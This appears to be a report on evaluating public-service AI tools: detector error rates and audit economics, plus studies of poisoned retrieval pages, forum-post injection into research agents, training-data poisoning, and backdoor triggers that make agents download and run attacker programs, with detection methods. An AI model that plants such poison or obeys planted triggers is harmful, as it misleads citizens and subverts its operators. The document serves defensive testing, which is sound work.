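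DHS also tested liveness checkers with spoofed faces. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that, of 12 systems that analyse a selfie without asking the user to do anything, eight met the threshold for accepting genuine users but only one met the threshold for stopping attacks. That system, made by Paravision, let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. A system that asked users to interact with it stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

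An older and larger evaluation found that detection depends heavily on the type of attack. In NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations. With false alarms held to 1%, four algorithms caught every attacker who impersonated someone by holding up a printed photo or a tablet. On another kind of impersonation, which NIST chose not to describe publicly, the best algorithm missed 13% of attacks.

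NIST also zoomed in on the photo and tablet attacks to hide the edges of the paper or screen and the attacker's hands. Error rates rose for every algorithm, which suggests the software had relied partly on seeing them. The algorithms date from early 2023, and newer ones may do better. Ngan and colleagues did not test injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and sends a false image straight to the software.

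These tests count errors across everyone, but agencies also need to know whether the errors affect some groups more than others. The General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people from five racial and ethnic groups for a study of identity checks that ran from August 2023 to April 2024. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) describes how each participant used their own phone to photograph an ID and take a selfie for each of five vendors, in random order. According to the website Digital Government Hub, one product wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, with no clear difference between groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. An agency that compared only overall rates might have bought the second product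 without learning about this difference.

### Why most flags can be wrong

To judge how far to trust a flag, a caseworker needs to know both the checker's error rates in the laboratory and the base rate, the share of all documents that are forged. Suppose, as before, that 1% of the invented service's 200,000 payslips are forged, but that its checker now catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine payslips.

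- Of 2,000 forgeries, it catches 1,800.
- Of 198,000 genuine payslips, it flags 3,960.
- Of 5,760 flags in total, 1,800 are right, or 31%.

So more than two thirds of the people under suspicion have done nothing wrong, even though the checker is right about 98% of honest applicants. If the laboratory had tested the same checker on 1,000 forgeries and 1,000 genuine payslips, it would have recorded 900 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, and could have announced that 98% of flags were right. That figure would be true of the laboratory's pile of documents and badly misleading about the office's. In general:

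share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, c is the share of forgeries caught and f is the share of genuine documents flagged. If only one payslip in a thousand were forged, the share would fall to about 4%. The base rate is therefore worth estimating before buying a checker, for example by verifying a random sample of payslips with employers.

Most checkers produce a score, and the agency chooses the threshold above which a document counts as suspect. A higher threshold flags fewer honest applicants but misses more forgeries. Ngan and Grother (2025) suggest in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that a passport office might set the threshold so that its reviewers can handle each day's false alarms. The housing office would get about 23 flags per working day, of which 16 would be false. If its staff could examine only ten a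 day, the other applicants would have to wait, and most of them would be honest people who need rent money. An agency has to consider how many cases its reviewers can handle, but it shouldn't choose the threshold on that basis alone.

If all 2,000 forgers switch to a technique that the checker catches only 60% of the time, it catches 1,200 of them and still flags 3,960 honest applicants, so 23% of flags are correct. The number of forgers who get through rises from 200 to 800. But the total number of flags falls from 5,760 to 5,160, and a manager who watched only that total might conclude that fraud was declining.

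### When lying pays

Whether people bother to forge anything depends partly on their chance of being caught. Suppose a lie brings in an extra amount G if nobody audits the claim. If the office does audit it, the liar loses that gain and pays a penalty P. With an audit probability of p, the expected profit from lying is:

(1 − p) × G − p × P

This is above zero when

p < G / (G + P)

If the gain is £1,000 and the penalty £4,000, lying pays as long as the office audits fewer than 20% of such claims. If the office only refuses the false claims it catches, the penalty is zero and lying pays at any audit rate below 100%. Repeated attempts also help forgers. With three independent attempts, a forger has a 78% chance of at least one success against a checker that catches 60% of forgeries, and a 27% chance against one that catches 90%. A test plan should therefore record what happens to people who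 are caught and how often they can reapply.

The formula assumes that an audit always uncovers the lie. If audits uncover only a share d of lies, the office has to compare p × d with the threshold. To deter the £1,000 lie, it would have to audit more than 22% of claims when audits uncover 90% of lies, and more than 33% when they uncover 60%.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend this reasoning to claims of many sizes. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for which applicants must claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. In their model the office announces an audit rate for each level of claim, and every applicant then picks the most profitable claim. A person entitled to payment i gains by claiming a higher payment k when

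pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k) > pay(i)

Here p(k) is the audit rate for claims at level k, and pen(k) is everything the liar loses in an audit, including the overpayment, so it corresponds to G + P above.

In an invented example with three payment levels, the housing service pays £200, £400 or £600, and an audit costs a liar £1,000. The office audits 30% of £600 claims and 5% of £400 claims. Someone entitled to £200 would get £300 on average by claiming £600 and £350 by claiming £400, so liars claim £400, which the office rarely audits. To stop them, it must audit more than 20% of the £400 claims and more than 40% of the £600 claims. Das and colleagues prove that there is always a cut-off entitlement below which people lie, all choosing whichever false claims pay best, and above which they tell the truth.

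Das and colleagues also plan for the worst case by assuming that applicants who are indifferent between lying and honesty do whatever hurts the office most. In one example with two levels of payment, everyone lies if the audit rate is below 25% and everyone is honest if it is above. The office's payoff is 0.25 at exactly 25%, but close to 1.875 just above it. No audit rate is best, because the office can always gain a little by moving closer to 25% from above. The paper therefore gives a fast method for finding a policy as close to optimal as the office likes.

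Their other results concern what the office knows and what it can afford:

- If the mix of applicants is unknown and keeps changing, the office can learn from experience, and its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks over time.
- Seeing the claims before setting the audit rates brings no advantage, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.
- Below a certain budget, everyone claiming the highest payment is a stable outcome whatever the office does.

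For the invented payments, that minimum budget would cover audits of 20% of applicants, or 40,000 a year. Few offices could manage that many full investigations. But many applicants would be honest even if they could gain money by lying, and most don't know the audit rate, so the model describes a worst case rather than a forecast of how many people will lie.

In the model, higher penalties never make the office or society worse off, because nobody makes an honest mistake and no audit wrongly accuses anyone. In a real housing office, a harsher penalty would also fall on an applicant who accidentally left out a digit.

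### Why tests on past fraud understate future loss

The easiest test material to get is the agency's own file of known forgeries, but that file contains only the ones somebody caught. Suppose an AI document checker missed 200 of last year's 2,000 forgeries and nobody found them later. The agency's records would list those 200 as genuine. If the agency reran the checker on the 1,800 known forgeries, it would score 100%, although its true catch rate was 90%.

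Forgers also switch to new tools, which can make their forgeries much harder to detect. One example is the face morph, which blends photos of two people into one picture so that both can use the same passport. NIST reports that the best detectors working from a single photo can catch up to 100% of morphs, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos, if they were trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, their accuracy can fall well below 40%.

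Detectors that compare the suspect photo with a second, trusted photo of the person are more consistent, and the best catch between 72% and 90% of morphed photos across different kinds of morphing software. According to Ngan and Grother, this is because single-photo detectors look for traces that common morphing methods leave in an image, while two-photo detectors usually use face recognition to check identity. The housing office could similarly confirm incomes with employers or the tax authority, since a new forging technique wouldn't change their records.

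If each missed forgery costs the housing service £3,000, then 200 misses cost £600,000 and 800 cost £2.4 million. Word of an easy method may also attract more forgers. If their number doubled to 4,000, the checker would miss 1,600 forgeries, at a cost of £4.8 million. The share of flags that were right would still rise from 23% to 38%, because there would be more forgeries to find.

Tests can also understate the catch rate, because specialists may make better forgeries than most applicants could, and some forgers will keep using crude methods that no longer work. This is another reason to report a separate catch rate for each method.

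To estimate how well a detector handles new production methods, the team can leave one method out of its training and then test the detector on that method. The test documents should also stay secret. Howard and colleagues note that developers can train on public collections, which makes their products look better in tests than in use. NIST keeps its test images secret, and its continuing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, holds false alarms at 0.3% to compare detectors fairly. The evaluation last added results in January 2026.

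The UK government's February 2026 case study, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, describes a framework for evaluating tools that detect AI-generated video, images and audio, and a live challenge event with more than 350 experts. The Home Office unit involved, quoted in Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis*, said that sixteen teams faced five scenarios and received new datasets at different times to test how well they adapted. The case study contains no error rates, so an agency can copy the design but can't use the event to choose a product.

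A housing office could run a smaller version by giving a red team a copy of the service, showing the team the verdict on each forged payslip and letting it revise the next one. After each round, the office would record the share of forgeries the service caught. It would pay the team according to how much money its false claims would have obtained.

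## Testing answers drawn from corrupted reference material

In the invented housing service, an intruder might change the income limit on a guidance page, or an editor might forget to update it in April. The chatbot would then quote the wrong figure and link to an official source. To measure the effect of this reference corruption, testers put similar errors into a copy of the documents and compare the chatbot's answers with those it gives from the clean documents.

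### Damaging a copy of the guidance

For the housing chatbot, the procedure would go like this:

1. Copy the document store, so that no member of the public ever sees a false page.
2. Collect questions whose answers depend on identifiable pages, and have a benefits lawyer write the correct answers. Real questions are best. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two public pilots, which is the sort of material a team could draw on.
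3. Make several damaged versions of each page. One gives last year's income limit, one has a digit missing, one contradicts itself and one contains irrelevant padding. Each kind of damage comes in mild and blatant forms.
4. Ask every question with no documents, with clean documents, with each kind of damage, and with a mixture. Keep the model, its instructions and the search settings the same throughout.
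5. Record which versions of which pages the system retrieved, as well as what it answered.

The model's performance with clean documents is the baseline, and the drop in performance with damaged documents is the resilience gap. The run without documents shows what the model remembers from its training. A planted page may also contain instructions to the model or end up in a later model's training data, but those attacks need different tests.

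### How much error exists before any attack

People already ask general chatbots about public services, and those chatbots often answer from memory. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Open Data Institute in London and its partners, measured how well this works for British government guidance. The researchers had a language model write 22,066 questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages. They put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to each of four OpenAI models, without supplying any documents.

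To score an answer, their software splits it into single claims and does the same with the reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, with a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

score = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 when the models saw no example answers. The medians were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, so most answers were good and a minority were very poor. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. That mistake could have led a parent to spend money on needless legal fees. The models also almost never declined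 to answer, with the highest rate for any model at 1.6%.

True claims that are missing from the reference also lower the score, so a score of 0.87 doesn't mean that 13% of the claims were false. The marking may also have been too generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained, yet its average score implies that the judge marked at least 77% of its claims as supported. A short reference seems unlikely to support so many. The judge was itself Llama 3.1 8B. The finding on refusals is more reliable because a separate classifier counted them.

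An agency's own baseline has to capture errors like these before the team corrupts any documents.

### RAGStress: five models and four kinds of damage

In October 2026, Yang, Ma and Du carried out nearly the whole procedure in *RAGSTRESS*, though with exam questions instead of government guidance. They took the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic subjects, and turned each into a short reference article that states the right answer. A language model then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, bringing the total to 182,546 documents. Every document had a label, so they could restrict a search to one kind of damage without changing the search system.

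There were four kinds of damage, each in three strengths:

- Factual corruption replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one.
- Contradiction left the right answer in place and added a statement that a different one was correct.
- Numeric typos dropped, added or swapped digits.
- Irrelevant filler added two or three sentences on another subject.

Three more conditions, with no documents, clean documents and an unfiltered mixture, brought the total to 15. Yang and colleagues put 700 questions to five models in each condition, for 52,500 answers. The system fetched five documents per question, and the prompt contained no warning that the documents might be wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three strengths for the conditions that had them.

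| Documents supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typos | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Irrelevant filler | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
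| Mixture | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

The five models score almost the same when given clean documents, so an agency that tested only in that condition might reasonably choose the cheapest. When the documents contain factual errors introduced by corruption, the models' scores differ by more than 47 points, and all five do worse than they do with no documents.

Accuracy without documents doesn't predict which models will hold up. Qwen3-32B beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points from memory, but its resilience gap under factual corruption is 70 points against 25 for Opus. (Yang and colleagues use "resilience gap" for the difference between two models' losses, so their published figures under that name are not comparable.)

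The strength of the corruption mattered less than its type. Under factual corruption, no model's accuracy varied by more than about three points between strengths. With contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right at both the mildest and strongest levels but only 41% at the medium level. A language model assigned the strengths and no person checked them, so the dip may come from how it wrote the medium versions. Even so, a team that tests only blatant errors can't assume it has covered the worst case.

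Accuracy on the mixture stayed between 75% and 95% even though about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged. This is less reassuring than it looks, because half of the damaged versions had typos or filler, which left the right answer in the document. The mixture also obscures differences between models. Sonnet and Qwen are less than a point apart on the mixture but 22 points apart under factual corruption.

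The test design limits what a public service can conclude from these numbers. The questions were multiple choice, so a model had no useful way to decline or to point out a conflict. One model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote all the errors, and two of the five models tested belong to the same family. In the tests of a single kind of damage, every document the system could find had that damage, whereas a real store would usually contain some correct pages. Yang and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to compare systems and kinds of error, not as a forecast of failure rates in use.

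The small effect of typos in RAGStress may not carry over to a benefits office's chatbot. In RAGStress, a typo changed a number but left the letter of the correct option intact, so a model could still pick the right letter. If a typo turns a £20,000 income limit into £2,000, the chatbot has no other source for the correct figure, so for a benefits office a wrong digit counts as factual corruption.

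These scores are also an imperfect measure of quality because, when every document is false, a model can only answer correctly by overriding the documents from memory. That works for exam questions, many of which were probably in the training data. But a housing chatbot needs to follow the page on the day after the income limit changes, when the page is right and the model's memory is out of date. The team should therefore add a test condition that RAGStress lacks, in which a clean page gives an invented new limit that no model could have learned. A model that keeps giving the old figure is unsuitable, however well it resists false pages.

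### One planted page and four system designs

RAGStress varied the model and kept the rest of the system fixed. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, did the reverse. All four of Korn's systems used the same model, GPT-5-mini, to answer 921 factual questions from a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each question there was one false document, and correct passages remained available. The systems differed in how they found and read the evidence:

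- The standard design fetches ten passages once and answers from them.
- The agent chooses its own searches and can search again.
- In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue, and another copy writes the answer.
- The recursive design writes code to work through everything on the topic, typically about 2,600 passages.

Korn tested two kinds of false document. One was a plain passage that stated a wrong answer, much as an outdated page would. The other was written to rank high in the search results and to describe the correct sources as out of date. The success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly from clean documents and for which it received the false document. The last two columns cover all 921 questions under the crafted attack.

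| Design | Success of plain passage | Success of crafted passage | Wrong answers | Gave both answers without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.3% | 81.9% | 72.5% | 10.9% |
| Agent | 14.9% | 43.8% | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% | 1.5% | 52.2% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% | 29.2% | 1.5% |

Attacks using one planted document succeeded between 24.4% and 81.9% of the time, even though the underlying model was the same. An agency that asks a supplier only which model it uses will therefore miss much of what determines the risk.

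The ranking depends, however, on what counts as a successful attack. Korn's rate for the debate design is close to the agent's, but only 14 of the debate design's 921 responses were wrong, so the rate must also count many responses that offered both answers. If only wrong answers count, the debate design is by far the safest, and the recursive design is no better than the agent. But the debate design is much less useful, because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions when all the documents were clean. Korn's version of it also differed from the original in ways that may have weakened it.

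The recursive design's advantage may come from better reasoning about conflicting evidence, or from the false document having less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. Korn's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The design is also slow, with a median of about 80 seconds per answer, compared with 11 for the agent and 6 for the standard design. These results come from one model and one set of short factual questions, and the attacker never adapted the false document to the recursive design.

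Recording what the system retrieved helps to explain the failures. A false page does harm only if the system finds it and then follows it, so roughly:

failure rate = share of questions for which it retrieves the page × share of those on which it follows the page

For the plain passage and the standard design, these shares were about 61.5% and 52.1%. Their product is 32%, close to the 32.8% Korn measured. The crafted passage reached the system almost every time and succeeded on 83% of all questions. Korn attributes 18 points of this 50-point increase to better retrieval and 32 to more persuasive wording. A better search filter would therefore have removed only part of the problem.

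The persuasive wording is a special problem for government because, when a benefit changes, an honest agency also publishes a notice that older sources are wrong and a new figure applies. A chatbot trained to distrust such notices would ignore real updates. It needs other evidence that a page is authentic and current, such as a publication record that page authors can't edit.

### Closed stores and the open web

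The Government Digital Service restricts GOV.UK Chat to guidance published on GOV.UK, so an outsider who wants to plant a false page must first get it onto the official site. A system that searches the open web has no such barrier, because anyone can post on a forum.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how text planted in a forum post affects research agents, which run many web searches and write a report from the results. An attacker can't predict the searches because the agents phrase their own, but related questions kept leading to the same few pages on sites such as Reddit. For each topic, the researchers picked the page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting a made-up product or business. They inserted the text between the search engine and the agent, so the real pages didn't change.

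Across three openly available agents and 176 questions, the altered page came up in 57–76% of runs. The final report named the made-up entity in 22–37% of all runs, or 38–51% of those in which the page came up. Software that looks for unnatural text helped little because the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary forum posts.

Blocking eight sites with user-generated content prevented the attack through those sites and lowered one agent's quality score only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues warn that the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand advice. That loss is probably acceptable for a housing office, since people don't go to it for other people's opinions on rules such as the income limit.

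The topics were mostly consumer matters, such as restaurants and cancelling a subscription, and none concerned entitlement to a benefit. Zhang and colleagues expect less exposure where official pages dominate the search results. In their test, questions about weight-loss supplements turned up almost no recurring forum pages, perhaps because health authorities cover the subject. A team can easily check its own exposure by running its test questions through the search engine and counting how many results come from pages that the public can edit.

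A closed store also has a drawback, which *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured on a government-funded Icelandic service about the European Union that was preparing for a referendum in August 2026. The researchers put the same 287 questions to two versions of the service's chatbot, one restricted to about 670 vetted articles and one able to search the web, and five social-science students reviewed the answers.

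Reviewers judged that the web version answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations and the closed version in 48.5%. But they flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web version's answers. They flagged at least one source in 6% of the closed version's answers, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because reviewers could flag the vetted articles only for being out of date. When the closed version answered, it was about as accurate as the web version.

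In the Icelandic study, web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to read well and stay on topic, so reviewers have to open the sources as well as read the answers. Adding a list of trusted sites to the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to only 21%, so an agency that wants its chatbot to use official sources has to restrict the search itself.

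### Outdated and contradictory official pages

Closing the store prevents outsiders from adding pages, but the pages already in it can still go out of date. The Icelandic articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and nobody had updated them since. The chatbot still performed fairly well, because many questions about 2026 matched nothing in the store, and 87% of the closed-store answers that failed to address the question included a notice that the material was insufficient. Outdated pages are a harder problem for the housing chatbot, because last year's page on the income limit perfectly matches a question about the limit, and its text may not show that the figure has changed.

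To test this, the team can change the limit on the main page in the copied store, leave the old figure in a leaflet, and ask the questions again. It should then repeat the test with the newer figure in the leaflet and the old one on the main page. If the chatbot gives the main page's figure both times, its answers depend on the page's prominence rather than its date. Repeating the test without the dates shows whether the chatbot uses them. The team should also measure how long a correction takes to reach the answers, because the search index may still hold the old text after an editor has fixed the page.

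An agency can repair these faults at the source because it owns the documents. Researchers have paid little attention to that kind of repair. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 42 papers mainly about corrupting stored knowledge and only four mainly about protecting or restoring it.

When two official pages conflict, the chatbot can pick one figure, answer but flag the conflict, or decline to answer. It should pick one if the pages' dates show which figure is current. If they don't, and the chatbot flags the conflict, it should name both pages and tell the user how to confirm the figure before applying. The Government Digital Service considers a partial answer, or none, better than a misleading one where guidance is limited.

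Whether a more cautious chatbot serves people better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Say one chatbot answers all of 1,000 difficult questions and gets 200 wrong, while another declines 400 and gets 30 wrong. The second gives 170 fewer wrong answers but refuses 400 questions, so it does less harm if a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a refusal (400 ÷ 170). A family given the wrong income limit can lose months of rent support, while a family refused an answer may only have to call a helpline. If the helpline has closed or nobody picks up, the more cautious chatbot may do more harm.

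To make that comparison, the team has to count five kinds of response separately: correct answers, correct answers that flag a conflict, answers that give both figures, refusals and wrong answers. It should do the same for clean documents, to catch a chatbot that is cautious about everything. People should check at least a sample of the flags, because when Korn had a language model sort the responses, only about half of those the model labelled as correct and flagging a conflict belonged in that category.

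## Testing for poisoned training data

Data poisoning is harder to repair than a bad guidance page, so it is important to find it early. Testers can check the training data before a model learns from it, or examine the finished model's behaviour and weights.

### Bias, lost ability and backdoors

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish poisoning that makes a model perform worse from poisoning that makes it serve the attacker, through a systematic bias or a backdoor. In the invented housing service, a poisoned chatbot might lose its ability to answer in Polish, or it might discourage everyone from appealing. A fraud score with a backdoor might rank most claims normally but always rank those that name a certain employer as low risk.

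Ordinary tests can catch the first two because they affect ordinary questions. The Polish answers would score below the baseline, and someone who read a few hundred answers about appeals would probably notice the slant.

A model with a backdoor handles ordinary cases normally. In training, the trigger appears almost only in poisoned examples, where the attacker's chosen behaviour always follows it, so the model learns to link the two. The other examples teach normal behaviour. A test on past applications therefore can't reveal the backdoor if none of them name the employer.

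### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, on the assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of it. If that share were 0.1%, for example, attacks would become harder as datasets grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch.

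The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that are adjusted during training), using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight set-ups in total. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data for each set-up, and ran every combination three times.

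Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues gave the trained models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the output. A rise of more than 50 indicated noticeably nonsensical text. Models of every size ended above 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

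For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but corrupting it took no more poisoned documents. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the poisoned documents being a smaller share of the text.

The figure of 250 applies only to making a model produce gibberish after a trigger. That is probably among the easier behaviours to teach a model, and it would be of little use to someone who wants a housing payment. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

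The broader finding, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, also held for the switch to German. It held again when the researchers fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, whether they mixed in 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

This makes spot checks of the data a weak defence. The largest model's training text came to 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at an assumed 1,000 tokens each. If k of N documents are poisoned and a reviewer reads n of them at random, then

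chance of reading at least one poisoned document = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 250 documents are poisoned, a random check of one million documents has about a 62% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3.1 million documents. Reading one million at a minute each would take one person about ten years of full-time work. If the reader recognises only half of the poisoned documents they read, the chance of finding any in that million falls to 38%. Finding one would give the team something to search for, but the other 249 would still be in the collection.

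Software can check every document, but it has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents. An attacker who plants 25,000, only about 0.01% of the collection, still gets 250 through. If the filter also discards 1% of clean documents, the developer loses 2.6 million of them. Banerjee and Aarne make the same calculation for a much larger model, trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would need to control just 0.00029% of the text.

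### From a comment section to a training set

Planted documents have no effect unless they reach the training set, and developers discard most of what they collect from the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would reach the training set in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Without posting anything on real sites, they scanned 181,857 saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and replaced the comments they found with short planted questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the tools that built Dolma 3, a public training set.

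Their estimate multiplies three shares:

- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% passed the filters for language, quality and other features.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to place 250 documents. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who posted only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 posts, if no moderator or spam filter removed any.

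These figures can't be combined with the threshold of 250 to give a forecast, because Souly and colleagues planted long passages of gibberish, while Graf and colleagues planted readable comments averaging about 38 words. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web text before training, which removed the gibberish kind of poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

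They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The bias had nearly disappeared, and it faded more in larger models than in smaller ones.

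Banerjee and Aarne cite one apparent case of successful data poisoning outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reported that text planted in public code repositories had entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get past its safety rules. This claim rests on the researcher's own account.

### Backdoors that survive later training

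A backdoor can survive later training much better than a general bias. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, in which a model reads web text. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Each model then went through three clean stages: fine-tuning on worked examples, training on human preferences, and practice on computer tasks with answers that software could check. This produced agents that run commands on a user's machine. The attacker wanted them to run a command that downloads and starts a program the attacker had chosen.

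The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of odd characters that an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would come up naturally on that company's computers. They also compared poisoned documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger with documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a technical manual might. The prose documents worked better, and the table shows how often they succeeded in the finished agents.

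| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Odd characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. A success rate of about 8% per try could produce the 92.7%. The measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it doesn't mean the agent obeyed nine times out of ten.

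The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the training set), far more than 250. With 2,500, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues tested these smaller amounts only with the odd characters as the trigger, so their experiments don't show how few documents the more dangerous file-path trigger would need.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

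In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models lost more of the planted bias, but here larger models kept more of the backdoor. This may be because later training includes many ordinary questions, which can correct a general preference, but never includes the trigger, so the model's response to the trigger isn't corrected. The two teams also used different amounts of training text, different behaviours and different measures, so other explanations are possible.

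For a public body, the most worrying triggers are terms it uses every day. An attacker targeting a housing office could choose the office's name or the number of one of its forms, and no filter could remove these from the office's files without making the system useless.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested what an auditor could find in a backdoored model without knowing the trigger. The auditor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models by fine-tuning six language models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, turn negative in tone or disparage a particular person.

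They describe four methods. A token look-up inserts candidate words one at a time into about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often the bad behaviour follows. Two search methods start from an arbitrary string and repeatedly change it to make the behaviour more likely. Curvature analysis measures how strongly an input and the model's parameters jointly affect the behaviour, and looks for inputs that suppress this link.

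The look-up ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates themselves, and a real auditor would not know whether the list included it. The look-up already needs about 3.6 million model responses for single words. An exhaustive search for two-word triggers is infeasible because 24,000 words make 576 million ordered pairs.

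Neither search method found the trigger. They found strings that worked as jailbreaks instead. The look-up had a similar problem, because almost any word could change the output of some models. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random words changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking did not show that it differed from other words.

Curvature analysis helped separate planted triggers from these accidental ones, removing most of the false candidates while keeping nearly all the real triggers. It still needs a list of candidates to sort. The cut-off is also uncertain, because the paper sets it at 0.70 when describing the method but uses 0.80 in the results, so the separation may be less clean on new models.

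In some models, poisoning changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 points, while other benchmarks barely changed. An auditor could look for this change, but would need an earlier or clean version of the model for comparison. Hu and colleagues didn't run TruthfulQA, so it isn't clear whether their backdoors would have affected its scores.

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, spent several years on the same problem in a programme called TrojAI. Research teams built backdoor detectors, and evaluators tested them on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

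Weight analysis and trigger inversion were the two most successful approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the team has known clean and poisoned models to learn from. Trigger inversion starts with a behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. It takes much more computing power, but was arguably more successful as models grew.

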